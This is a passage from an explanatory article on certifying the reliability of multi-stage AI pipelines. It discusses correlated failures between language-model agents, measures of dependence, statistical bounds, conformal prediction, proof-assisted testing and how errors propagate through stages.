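| Different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% |

When the two agents were copies of one model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions where at least one did. The chain succeeded on 59.7% of missions. The weaker agent's success rate, which is the upper limit for the chain, was 60.6%, a much better estimate for this chain than the 38.1% given by multiplying the two agents' success rates.

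Replacing the second copy with a different model weakened the association. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same in two smaller sets of missions, one with two agents working in parallel and the other with three agents, two of which had to succeed. The difference between using a shared model and using different models was statistically significant in all six comparisons.

They had also predicted that changing the vendor would weaken the association further, and they report that it didn't. This is weak evidence about vendors in general, because they tried only one replacement model from each side. But in the parallel arrangement, their preferred measure did fall significantly when the vendor changed, although other measures didn't.

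The replacement models also differed in ability. For example, ministral-8b failed much more often than the model it replaced, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a weaker one. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with models matched on failure rate.

In their example of the harm to redundancy, two of three workers must succeed. Each worker is right on 61% of missions, so one worker alone fails on 39%. If the workers failed independently, the group would fail on 33.8%. With dependence like that in the experiment, they estimate that it would fail on about 37%, so the two extra workers would cut the failure rate by about 2 percentage points instead of 5.

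The 37% is only an illustration, because data on pairs of workers don't determine how often at least two of the three fail. If every pair had an overlap of 83%, meaning that both workers failed on 83% of the missions where either did, the group could fail on anywhere from 35% to 43% of missions. At the upper end, it would do worse than a single worker. (The paper also offers a way to certify a lower limit on reliability from such data.)

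### Shared blind spots and errors passed on

Two agents in a chain may fail together because both misinterpret the same refund policy, or because the first misinterprets it and gives the second a bad input. If the agents instead did the same task separately for redundancy, a shared misinterpretation would still make both fail, but neither would pass its errors to the other.

The results from the two-agent chain don't show which of these explanations is right. They don't test C5 either, because C5 concerns only missions with a good handoff, while the reported counts include every mission. If every failure by A spoiled the handoff, and every bad handoff made B fail, then B would fail whenever A did. C5 would still hold, because every good handoff would come from a mission in which A succeeded.

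The other two arrangements provide better evidence of shared blind spots, because the agents in them never saw each other's output. In the group of three, two workers ran mistral-small-24b throughout, and both failed on 83–85% of the missions where either did. This pair also served as a control. Its composition never changed, and Bhardwaj and colleagues found no significant change in its association in any of 15 comparisons. (The agents ran with little randomness in their outputs, so some of this overlap may come from one model giving nearly the same answer twice.)

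Errors passed from the first agent to the second also appear to matter. In a secondary run of 1,901 missions, a stronger model, grok-4.5, went first and mistral-small-24b went second. The second agent failed on 5.9% of missions, compared with 37.2% in the main experiment, where both agents were copies of mistral-small-24b. The two runs used different missions from the same generators. Most of the second agent's failures in the main experiment therefore probably depended on what it received. With two copies of one model, many failures may have had two sufficient causes, because the second copy received a bad input on a mission it would have failed anyway.

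A developer could separate the two causes by running the second agent twice on each mission, once with the first agent's actual output and once with a correct output prepared in advance. A bad handoff can't cause failures in the run with the correct output, so if those failures still coincide with the first agent's, the same missions are hard for both agents. The developer could then repeat the test with a different model as the second agent to see how much of the overlap comes from sharing a model.

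Li ran an experiment of roughly this kind, in which a language model first classified network traffic into one of five categories and then identified the variant of attack. Each stage returned a set of plausible labels and failed if the set omitted the correct label. To score the second stage, Li used the version of the model trained for the true category, so a first-stage error couldn't cause a second-stage error.

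On one of the two datasets, the correlation between the stages' failures averaged 0.51 whether one model did both stages or two different models did them. It fell to 0.01 when Li shuffled the second stage's results so that they no longer matched the first stage's inputs. On the other dataset, all three correlations were close to zero. So on the first dataset some traffic was hard at both stages for every model, and sharing a model had no detectable effect.

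The experiments gave the models different kinds of tasks, which may explain why this result appears to contradict those for copies of mistral-small-24b. The copies worked in parallel on the same mission, so if one misread a policy, the others probably would too. Li's two stages had different tasks and separately fine-tuned weights, so there is less reason to expect a weakness at the first task to reappear at the second. In a document pipeline, three extraction prompts to one model are like the copies, while extraction and writing are more like Li's stages.

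Li also found that the way a test is scored can create dependence. An earlier version of the experiment gave an average correlation of 0.78, but the second stage's label was just the first stage's label under another name in all 20,958 samples. When Li replaced the second task with a separate one, the average fell to 0.30. Similarly, if a developer's extraction test requires figures from the right firm, a retrieval error is usually an extraction error by definition. The joint success rate is still correct, but the correlation isn't evidence that the two models have similar weaknesses.

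### Choosing a measure of dependence

To measure dependence, we first sort the test questions into four groups: a where both components fail, b where only the first fails, c where only the second fails, and d where neither fails. Three common measures then combine these counts in different ways:

- The overlap is a/(a + b + c), the share of questions with any failure on which both fail.
- The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two failure indicators. It equals their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations.
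- The odds ratio is ad/(bc). It compares the odds that the second component fails when the first fails, a/b, with the odds when the first succeeds, c/d.

In the two-agent chains, these measures rank the replacement models differently.

| Second agent | Overlap | Phi | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 90.0% | 0.92 | 784 |
| Same vendor | 73.6% | 0.75 | 131 |
| Different vendor | 79.4% | 0.82 | 107 |

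Changing the vendor as well as the model increased the dependence as measured by the overlap and phi, but slightly reduced it as measured by the odds ratio. The difference in the odds ratio wasn't statistically significant.

The overlap and phi reversed because ministral-8b, the same-vendor replacement, failed on 50.8% of missions while its partner failed on 39.3%. Even if ministral-8b had failed on every mission its partner failed, the overlap would have been 39.3/50.8, or 77%, and the actual overlap of 73.6% was close to that maximum. The different-vendor pair had similar failure rates, so its maximum was 97%, and its actual overlap of 79.4% was much further below the maximum. Phi has a similar limit, which is 0.79 for the same-vendor pair and 0.98 for the different-vendor pair.

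The odds ratio has no such limit. If we double the number of missions that the first agent fails and keep the second agent's failure rate on them the same, both a and b double, so ad/(bc) doesn't change. It also doesn't change if we double the missions that the second agent fails in the same way, because a and c both double.

But an odds ratio depends on which questions are in the test. The two extraction models from the easy-and-hard example have an odds ratio of 2.6 and an overlap of 11%. If we add easy documents until only 10% are hard, the odds ratio rises to 15, although the models behave as before on every document. The overlap stays at 11%, because documents on which neither model fails don't affect it. Failures were rare in the chain that began with grok-4.5, which may partly explain why it had a higher odds ratio than the two copies of mistral-small-24b but an overlap of only 29%.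 Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against comparing odds ratios across such different failure rates.

They disclose that they had preregistered a different measure and chose to emphasise the odds ratio after seeing the reversal. The preregistered measure, twice the covariance, also shows more dependence for two copies than for either replacement.

The covariance is the most useful number for predicting a system's reliability because it exactly equals the error in the product rule. It was 21.6 percentage points for two copies of the same model, 18.2 for the same-vendor pair and 19.1 for the different-vendor pair. All three are large, so using a different model didn't make the product rule accurate.

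A developer choosing a backup also needs to know how often it succeeds when the main component fails. The second copy of mistral-small-24b was right on 8.0% of the missions that the first copy got wrong. The different-vendor model was right on 12.7% of those. Ministral-8b was right on only 2.8%, even though its failures were less strongly associated with the first agent's. A model that fails on different missions can still be a poor backup if it fails often. These figures come from chains, so they would probably be higher for backups that didn't receive the first agent's output.

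### How common is shared failure?

Models of very different kinds can fail on the same inputs if they learn from the same data. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two classifiers on 82,332 records of network traffic: a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the labels of the most similar past cases. The random forest was wrong on 19.3% of records and the nearest-neighbour method on 19.7%. Both were wrong on 13.4%, which is 3.53 times the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent.

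Such ratios are hard to compare across experiments because their maximum depends on how often the components fail. The maximum is about 5 when two components each fail about 20% of the time, and 100 when each fails 1% of the time. Two copies of mistral-small-24b had a ratio of only 2.5, despite a stronger association, because they failed so often.

The classifiers were part of a system that used disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. The two agreed in 57.2% of the system's errors, so sending only disagreements to human review would have missed those errors. McDonnell and colleagues also found that making the random forest larger raised its accuracy slightly but reduced disagreement from 15.3% to 13.8% of records. They suggest that better components can make disagreement less useful for detecting errors. The effect was small, and they also changed the number of input features,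 so this comparison doesn't establish the cause.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on language models. It compares the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, which had more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

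These percentages don't measure how often both models fail, so we can't put them into the formula for two components. But they matter for voting, where two wrong models can outvote a right one only if they give the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more on their wrong answers. This is some evidence that vendors do matter, and it comes from far more models than the two-agent experiment used. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. Mistakes in the answer keys could contribute to this, since accurate models would agree on the true answer and the leaderboard would mark them wrong.

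Majority voting can improve accuracy much less when models' errors are correlated. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used three language models, each about 82% accurate, to decide how real-world bets had turned out. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been about 91% accurate. The errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, and the vote gained about 1 percentage point instead of 9.

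In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's shortfall to the models failing together, but an equal vote also gives the weakest models as much weight as the strongest, which could account for some of it.

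Shared mistakes also make a model less reliable at checking another model's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The overstatement tended to be larger for models from the same company. A developer who measured the extraction stage this way would get a reliability figure that was too high. The product rule underestimates the pipeline's reliability when the stages are positively dependent, but that might not be enough to offset the error.

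## What can be certified without assuming independence?

If a developer runs the whole pipeline on 299 randomly chosen questions and every answer is right, they can claim at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence. They don't need to know whether the stages fail together, because the runs include any dependence between them.

### Running the whole pipeline

If the pipeline's true reliability is below 99%, the chance of n right answers in a row is less than 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So a developer who claims 99% reliability only after 299 right answers out of 299 has less than a 5% chance of making that claim when the true reliability is lower.

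More generally, ruling out a failure rate above f takes about 3/f runs without a failure. If some runs fail, the developer can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the reliability at which a result at least this good would occur 5% of the time. With one failure, certifying 99% reliability takes 473 runs. Bhardwaj and colleagues include a proof that this bound is too high at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size and the true reliability.

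Good pipelines often fail such a test. A pipeline that is 99.5% reliable has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure.

A direct test of the final answer also accounts for repairs by later stages and for failures that the stages' own tests miss. But it isn't always practical:

- Failures may have to be very rare. A limit of one failure in 100,000 questions takes about 300,000 runs without a failure.
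- Each run may be expensive, because a person has to check the answer or a computer has to simulate a car journey.
- The pipeline may change. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit each certificate to one distribution of questions, one set of model versions and one arrangement of the stages. A developer who changes a prompt every week would need about 15,000 checked answers a year to keep a 99% claim current.

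The developer also has to fix the number of runs in advance. Someone who starts counting again after each failure would eventually see 299 right answers in a row from almost any pipeline.

Bhardwaj and colleagues adapt a betting method that lets a developer check the results after every run and stop at any time. Suppose the developer wants to show that reliability is above 80%. They start with an imaginary £1, multiply it by 1.125 after each success and halve it after each failure. If the true reliability is 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so they can't expect to make money. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching £20 to 1 in 20. If the developer does reach £20, they can stop and claim with 95% confidence that reliability is above 80%. With no failures, this takes 26 runs.

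In a simulation of 8,000 systems that were exactly 80% reliable, at most 4.7% ever reached £20, whichever of six bet sizes was used. The method doesn't require the runs to be independent. But it rules out only that the chance of success, given the earlier results, was at most 80% on every run. If reliability changes over time, reaching £20 shows only that it was above 80% at some point. The software that accompanies the paper kept its certificate through 340 consecutive failures, which is mathematically correct but would not reassure a user.

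### How joint successes raise the floor

Without runs of the whole pipeline, a developer can still use the Fréchet floor, but it is often too low to be useful. For the four stages at 75%, it is zero.

A developer can raise the floor by measuring how often stages succeed together. Take three stages that each succeed with probability p, and suppose any two of them both succeed with probability q. Stage 1 succeeds on a share p of the questions. Stage 2 also succeeds on a share q, so it fails on p − q of the questions that stage 1 gets right. The same is true of stage 3. Even if stages 2 and 3 never fail on the same one of these questions, the share on which all three stages succeed is at least

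p − 2(p − q) = 2q − p.

If p is 0.6 and q is 0.465, the floor is 0.93 − 0.6 = 0.33, or 33%. The Fréchet floor for the same stages is zero, and the product rule gives 21.6%. Given the pair data, the three stages must therefore succeed together more often than the product rule predicts, whatever the dependence between them. The ceiling is 46.5%, because all three stages can't succeed together more often than any two of them do.

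These figures can't justify a higher floor, because the following results for 1,000 questions match them exactly:

- All three stages succeed on 330 questions.
- Each pair succeeds without the third stage on 135 questions, which makes 405 in total.
- All three stages fail on the other 265.

Each stage then succeeds on 330 + 135 + 135 = 600 questions, and each pair succeeds together on 330 + 135 = 465.

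If m stages each succeed with probability p, and every pair succeeds together with probability q, the same argument gives a floor of (m − 1)q − (m − 2)p on the pipeline's reliability. For four stages that are each 75% reliable, with every pair succeeding together on 70% of questions, the floor is 60%. It would be zero if only the individual reliabilities were known.

### A floor from a linear program

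Real stages differ from each other, and a developer can only estimate p and q from a sample. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a general method that allows for both:

1. List every pattern of success and failure. For m stages there are 2ᵐ patterns, so four stages have 16.
2. Treat the probability of each pattern as an unknown. These probabilities can't be negative, and they add up to 1. The probability that a given pair of stages both succeed is the sum of the probabilities of the patterns in which they do.
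3. Measure how often each stage succeeds and how often each pair succeeds together. For four stages, this means four single shares and six pair shares. The developer can also measure the four triples.
4. Put a confidence interval around each measured share. If the whole certificate may be wrong 5% of the time and there are ten shares, each interval may miss the true value 0.5% of the time.
5. Consider every way of assigning probabilities to the patterns that agrees with all the intervals, and find the one with the lowest probability that all the stages succeed. That lowest probability is the certified floor.

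Step 5 is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to minimise and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Standard software solves such problems exactly.

The floor is valid however the stages' failures are related. The intervals' chances of missing add up to at most 5%, so with probability at least 95% every interval contains its true value. When they all do, the true probabilities of the patterns are one of the assignments the program minimizes over, so the floor can't be higher than the true reliability.

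Bhardwaj and colleagues tried the method on four copies of one model over 717 missions. They call this four-stage data, but the copies worked on each mission in parallel, as they would for a vote, rather than in a chain. All four succeeded on 53.28% of missions.

| Shares measured | Possible range if the shares were exact | Certified floor |
|---|---|---|
| Singles and pairs | 50.77% to 55.65% | 24.55% |
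| Singles, pairs and triples | 52.72% to 53.42% | 41.16% |

Adding the triples raised the certified floor by 16.6 percentage points on the same missions.

Most of the gap between the observed 53% and the floor of 25% comes from the small sample. If the developer knew the pair shares exactly, the floor would be almost 51%. With 717 missions, each interval extends about 5 points on either side of the measured share. For four alike stages the floor is 3q − 2p, so if q is 5 points lower than measured and p is 5 points higher, the floor drops by 25 points. Larger samples narrow the gap considerably. In the chain of two copies, with 6,000 missions, the certified floor was 58.2% and the observed success rate was 59.7%.

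Measuring more shares can also lower the floor, because the same 5% must cover more intervals and each one gets wider. A developer can prevent this by choosing in advance the largest set of shares they might use and setting the widths for that set. Doing so in the experiment would have lowered the floor from pairs by about 1 point.

For these 717 missions a direct test was better. All four copies ran on every mission, so the developer could count the missions on which all four succeeded, and the Clopper–Pearson bound from that count is about 50%. Bhardwaj and colleagues also prefer the direct bound when it is available. The linear program is useful when no question has results for every stage, for example because people grade only two of the four stages on each question. Such gaps are less common in a chain, because a developer has to run extraction to see how retrieval and calculation do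 on the same question. But grading extraction's output may still be the expensive part.

The method also becomes impractical for long pipelines. A pipeline with twenty stages has more than a million patterns, and Bhardwaj and colleagues say that fifty stages are infeasible.

### Why a fitted model can get worse with more data

A developer could instead assume a particular form of dependence and estimate its strength from data. Reliability engineers often use a one-factor Gaussian copula, in which each question has a hidden, normally distributed difficulty that affects all the stages, and each stage adds its own independent, normally distributed noise.

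Fitted to three stages with p = 0.6 and q = 0.465, the model gives a joint success rate of 39.2%. But any rate from 33% to 46.5% is consistent with these values of p and q. The 39.2% figure depends on the model's assumptions about the distributions, which the pair data can't confirm.

Suppose the true rate is 33%. As the developer collects more data, the fitted figure settles at 39.2% and its margin of error shrinks towards zero. The lower end of the margin may still reach 33% with a small sample, but it almost never does with a large enough one, so the developer reports a lower limit that is too high. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that the probability of a correct limit tends to zero as the sample grows.

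They also simulated it, with 200 datasets at each sample size. The limits were supposed to be correct 95% of the time.

| Missions per dataset | Fitted model, true rate 33% | Fitted model, data generated by the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

The floor from the linear program was correct in all 1,600 datasets.

The 33% case is the worst possible for these values of p and q, and real components may be much closer to the model. The simulation shows that single and pair data aren't enough to tell when a fitted model is this wrong, not that fitted models usually are. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore report the fitted figure only as a diagnostic. If it is far above the floor from the linear program, the developer has a reason to measure more joint successes.

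### Calibrating the largest stage score

Each stage could also return several candidate outputs when it is unsure. For example, extraction might return both 463 million and 436 million from a blurred scan. Conformal prediction sets how many candidates to return so that the right one is among them with a chosen probability. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies it to a whole pipeline.

The method scores each candidate by how poorly it fits the model's predictions, for example as 1 minus the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose the target is 90% and the developer has 1,000 calibration questions with known correct outputs for every stage. They run the pipeline on each question, score the correct output at each stage, and keep only the largest score. The threshold is the 901st smallest of the 1,000 scores they kept. In use, each stage returns every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold.

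This works because, if a new question is no different in kind from the 1,000 in the calibration set, its largest score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001 when ranked with theirs. That score is therefore at or below the threshold with probability at least 901/1,001, or just over 90%. When it is, so are the question's other scores, and every stage's candidates include the correct output.

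The stages can depend on each other in any way, because the argument uses only one number per question. A developer could instead calibrate the three stages separately, with a target of 96.7% each, and add up the failure rates. That also guarantees 90%, but it doesn't account for any overlap between the stages' failures.

The method does require exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 1,001 questions is equally likely. This is true if the developer draws all of them at random from the same source. It fails if the calibration questions are about last year's reports, if the mix of questions changes, or if the developer replaces a model after calibration.

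Even when the questions are exchangeable, the 90% is an average over questions, so the rate on hard questions can be much lower. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration questions, the true rate for one set typically differs from the target by about a percentage point.

Kotte's experiment used a three-stage pipeline that finds names in news text, links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and assigns it one of 18 types. Kotte used 1,000 sentences for calibration and 500 for testing. With a target of 90%, all three scores were within their thresholds on 96.4% of test sentences. The figure was 93.4% when Kotte divided the permitted error equally among the stages, and 86.5% when each stage had its own 90% target. The average number of candidates was 1.083 for all three methods.

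These results are less reassuring than they look. Kotte's theorem also sets an upper limit on coverage, about 90.1% here, so 96.4% is too high. Many identical scores could cause this. With a target of 80%, coverage was only 76.6%.

One likely reason is that the calibration and test sentences weren't exchangeable. Kotte pooled the two sets and split them again at random 200 times. For the stage that finds names, with a 95% target, the random splits gave average coverage of 95.0% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, but the original split gave 90.6%. Kotte presents the random splits as a check that the code works, and they support that, but the gap between them and the original split also suggests that the two sets differ.

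The scores are a bigger problem. As the paper defines them, they measure each model's confidence in its own preferred output, not in the correct one. A sentence therefore counts as covered if all three models are confident enough, even if all three are wrong, and a pipeline that was always wrong could still reach 90% coverage. Neither this experiment nor the 100% coverage that Kotte reports on Twitter posts and Wikipedia text shows how often the pipeline's candidates included the right answer.

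The theorem itself doesn't have this problem if developers calibrate with the scores of correct outputs. But they then need correct outputs for every stage, whereas a direct test needs only correct final answers.

### Combining tests with proofs

A developer may be able to prove that a pipeline works under some conditions and need tests only for the rest. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that does this for systems such as cars and drones. For each contract, it produces a lower limit on the probability that the contract holds, together with a confidence in that limit. The evidence can be of three kinds:

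- A proof that the proof assistant Lean has checked gives a probability of 1.
- Simulated tests give a Clopper–Pearson bound.
- An assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification, gives whatever probability and confidence the user enters.

Suppose one contract holds with probability at least p₁, with confidence c₁, and another holds with probability at least p₂, with confidence c₂. The tool concludes that both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, with confidence c₁c₂. This probability bound is the Fréchet floor for two components, so it holds whether or not their failures are related.

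Vin and colleagues assume that the evidence for different contracts is independent, meaning that an error in one limit doesn't make an error in the other more likely. They need this assumption only to multiply the confidences. Without it, they could add up the chances of error instead. For two limits at 99.9% confidence each, this would lower the combined confidence only from 99.8001% to 99.8%.

Their main example is an emergency braking system that must keep a car at a safe distance from the car in front. It has three distance sensors:

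- The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough.
- The laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain, snow or similar obstruction in the air.
- The camera uses a learned model and has no guarantee.

The system takes the median of the three readings. If two readings are within a metre of the true distance, the median is too, because it either is one of those two readings or lies between them. So when the radar and laser guarantees both apply, the system's estimate is accurate whatever the camera reports. Vin and colleagues proved this property of the median in Lean.

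Both guarantees apply in 35% of the scenes that the simulator generates. The tool counts those scenes as passes for the distance estimate without simulating them and spends all the testing time on the other 65%. After eight hours, it certified with 99.8% confidence that the whole system keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%. Without the manufacturers' guarantees, eight hours of tests certified a probability of at least 91.55% at the same confidence. The method that used the guarantees had already passed 91.55% after 15 minutes.

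In another example, a drone flies along a wall in wind, and its sensor guarantees and other rated conditions all apply in 53% of scenes. After eight hours, the certified probability was 99.81% with the proofs and 99.61% without them, both at 99.9% confidence. The proofs roughly halved the upper bound on the failure rate, from 0.39% to 0.19%. We'd expect roughly this if the tool has to simulate only half of the scenes and can get through twice as many in the same time.

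(Vin and colleagues wrote the Lean proofs for the car by hand, which took a long time. For the drone, they used the AI coding tool Claude Code, which took a few minutes. Lean checks the proofs either way, so a mistake by the AI tool can't make a false proof pass.)

These figures rely on assumptions that the tests didn't check. The braking example assumes that full braking slows the car by a stated amount with probability at least 99%, so the combined result could never exceed 99%. It also assumes the sensor manufacturers' guarantees are true. The tests apply only to the simulated car, because Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

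A developer could treat the document pipeline similarly if some firms label the figures in their accounts in a machine-readable format. The developer could extract the labelled figures with ordinary code, and use and test the extraction model only on the other firms. If 35% of questions are about firms with labelled accounts, and tests show that the model is at least 90% reliable on the rest, extraction as a whole is at least 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.9 = 93.5% reliable.

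### When the test runs depend on each other

Most of these methods don't assume that the stages are independent, but they still assume that the test questions are. Suppose a developer asks ten questions about each of 30 annual reports, and all 300 answers are right. If the ten answers about a report tend to be right or wrong together, the developer has run closer to 30 independent tests than 300, and 30 tests without a failure support a claim of only about 90% accuracy.

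This is harder to avoid with agents that act over long periods, because each action changes the situation for the next one. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, consider a care robot that has to visit three rooms, check whether the residents need water, and avoid disturbing them while they rest. They propose three layers of checks:

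- The user layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the care home's policies, before the robot observes anything.
- The operational layer uses sensor data to check that current conditions are ones the robot is certified for. For example, it might block a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
- The functional layer checks the robot's movements while it acts.

Each layer has a contract, and its guarantee provides the assumption of the next layer.

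If three guarantees hold with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, the probability that all three hold is at least p_U + p_O + p_F − 2, the Fréchet lower bound. For 99%, 98% and 97%, the bound is 94%. If the developer instead knows the probability that each guarantee holds when the earlier ones do, multiplying those probabilities gives the exact probability that all three hold.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that three layers are required, as their title claims, because each kind of safety depends on information that becomes available at a different time, so no check at a single time can cover all three. This doesn't rule out a single program that runs throughout and checks each property as soon as the information arrives, because they count such a program as containing the three layers implicitly.

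Bensalem and colleagues also acknowledge that developers don't yet have a good way to estimate the probabilities. An agent's records aren't independent samples from a fixed distribution, and they list estimating bounds from such records as an open problem. Until somebody solves it, the 94% figure is only as reliable as the three numbers used to calculate it.

Developers can at least check how strongly successive test results are related. Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for correlations between each agent's failures on nearby missions and found that these correlations reduced the effective number of missions by about 13% in the worst case. When the researchers assumed a reduction of a third instead, the floor for the four copies fell from 41.16% to 38.47%. But a program generated those missions independently of each other, so questions from real users may be much more closely related.

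## How do errors measured as distances grow along a pipeline?

If extraction misreads the 2024 profit as 413 million instead of 412 million, the growth rate comes out as 12.1% instead of 12.4%. This lowers the success rate as much as any other failure would, but measuring the error as a distance shows that the answer is nearly right. To bound the distance at the end of a pipeline, we need each stage's own error and its gain, which is the largest factor by which the stage can enlarge a difference between two inputs.

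### The error recursion

Let eₖ be the distance between the pipeline's actual value after stage k and the correct value. Let εₖ be the stage's local error, meaning the most that its output can be off when its input is correct, and let Lₖ be its gain. Then

eₖ ≤ εₖ + Lₖeₖ₋₁.

To see why, suppose stage k also runs on the correct input. The result is at most εₖ from the correct output. It is also at most Lₖeₖ₋₁ from the actual output, because both came from the same stage and their inputs were eₖ₋₁ apart. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the actual and correct outputs is at most the sum of these two bounds, εₖ + Lₖeₖ₋₁.

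If the user's input is exact, applying this three times gives

e₃ ≤ ε₃ + L₃ε₂ + L₃L₂ε₁.

In general, the bound multiplies each stage's local error by the gains of all the later stages. The table shows the bound when every stage has a local error of 0.01.

| Gain of every stage | After 3 stages | After 10 stages | First stage's share after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0175 | 0.01998 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 10% |
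| 2 | 0.07 | 10.23 | 50% |

With a gain of 0.5, the bound on the total error stays below 0.02 however long the chain is. With a gain of 2, it roughly doubles with each added stage. Real errors may partly cancel, but they can also reach the bound. For example, if every stage should double its input but instead doubles it and adds 0.01, the error after three stages is exactly 0.07, which equals the bound.

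When failure rates are added up, a percentage point counts the same at every stage, but the effect of an error measured as a distance depends on where it occurs. If gains are above 1, the developer should usually work on the early stages, because every later stage enlarges their errors. If gains are below 1, the last stage matters most.

We can work out the gain of the document pipeline's calculation stage. An error of 1 million in the 2024 profit changes the growth rate by about 0.27 percentage points, and the same error in the 2025 profit changes it by about 0.24. To keep the growth rate within 0.1 points of its true value, extraction therefore has to get both figures to within about 0.19 million. Accounts rounded to the nearest million can't support that guarantee, even if extraction copies them perfectly.

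The gain also depends on the firm. If profit rose from 4 million in 2024 to 9 million, the growth rate is 125%, but misreading the 4 as a 3 makes it 200%. As the 2024 profit approaches zero, the gain grows without limit. A contract that only requires a 2024 profit above zero therefore doesn't bound the gain, so the developer has to set a higher minimum.

Measuring relative error instead can help. If each profit is off by at most 1%, their ratio is off by at most about 2%, however small the profits are.

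### Where to measure the local error

The argument compared the actual output with what the same stage would produce from the correct input. We could instead compare it with what a perfect stage would produce from the actual input. The recursion looks the same, but the two versions need different evidence:

- In the original version, the developer measures the local error on correct inputs and needs the gain of the learned stage.
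- In the alternative version, the developer measures the local error on the inputs that the pipeline actually sends and needs only the gain of the perfect stage.

The alternative is attractive when the correct function is simple, but earlier errors may push the stage's inputs into a region where its local error is much larger. For example, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a small neural network to compute x² for x between −1 and 4, where its error was at most 0.27. Outside that range, a network of this type continues in a straight line. Even if the line had the ideal slope of 8 at x = 4, it would give 32 at x = 6 instead of 36.

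### Loops

If a loop runs the same stage repeatedly, the recursion applies with rounds in place of stages. Each round's bound depends only on the round before, so the reasoning isn't circular.

With a gain L below 1, the bound on the error approaches ε/(1 − L), and the effect of the initial error fades. For example, with a local error ε of 0.01 and a gain of 0.5, the limit is 0.02, and after ten rounds an initial error of 1 adds only about 0.001 to the bound. With a gain of 1, the bound grows by ε every round. With a gain above 1, it grows exponentially, so the developer has to cap the number of rounds. After five rounds with a gain of 2, the error is at most 31 times the local error.

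If a loop contains several stages, the product of their gains determines whether errors die out. Suppose the first stage has a gain of 4 and the second has a gain of 0.2, so the product is 0.8. If each has a local error of 0.01, the bound settles at 0.25 after the first stage and 0.06 after the second. One stage can therefore amplify errors without making the loop unstable.

This only works if the actual run and the correct run go through the loop the same number of times. If the writing stage sends a new query to retrieval in only one of the runs, the recursion can't be applied to the extra round, which has no match in the other run.

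### The perturbation budget

We can multiply gains in the same way to find how much a user's input can change without changing the final decision. Suppose each stage i has a margin mᵢ and a gain gᵢ. If the stage's input moves by less than mᵢ, its decision stays the same and its output moves by at most gᵢ times as much.

A change of size b in the user's input has grown to at most g₁b when it reaches stage 2, and g₁g₂b when it reaches stage 3. Each of these must be smaller than the margin of the stage it reaches. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (May 2026) therefore gives the budget as

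B = the minimum over stages i of mᵢ/(g₁ × … × gᵢ₋₁).

Suppose a pipeline has three stages, each with a margin of 0.4, and the first two have gains of 2 and 3. The stages limit the change in the pipeline's input to 0.4, 0.4/2 = 0.2 and 0.4/(2 × 3) ≈ 0.067, so the third stage sets the budget at 0.067. It is the weakest link because the earlier stages enlarge the change before it arrives. Halving the first stage's gain would double the budget to 0.133, but raising the first or second stage's margin would not change it.

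This minimum is a guaranteed lower bound, unlike the minimum of several reliabilities. No change smaller than the budget alters the decision, and some larger changes may not alter it either. But an unchanged decision isn't necessarily right. If the pipeline answers a question wrongly, it will give the same wrong answer to every rewording within the budget.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* reports a machine-checked proof in Lean of the theorem for two stages. The budget formula and the theorem for any number of stages have the status "specified", meaning that the paper states them precisely but Lean hasn't checked them. This isn't a serious gap, because the general theorem follows by a short induction.

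The numbers that go into the formula are harder to justify. In the paper's illustrative seven-stage pipeline, the gains are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the budget is 0.12, which is the margin of the first stage. A gain of 0 is correct for a threshold as long as the input stays within the margin, because the output then doesn't change. No stage after that can limit the budget. But the paper also assigns a gain of 0 by convention to stages that read text for which no distance is available. This assumes that the stage's output won't change, which is what the developer wanted to prove.

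The 0.12 is also a distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts in the retrieval stage, not between questions. The paper takes this margin from the largest movement of an embedding it finds over a declared set of paraphrases. An encoder whose embeddings move more under paraphrase would then get a larger margin, which seems backwards unless a separate test shows that retrieval tolerates the movement.

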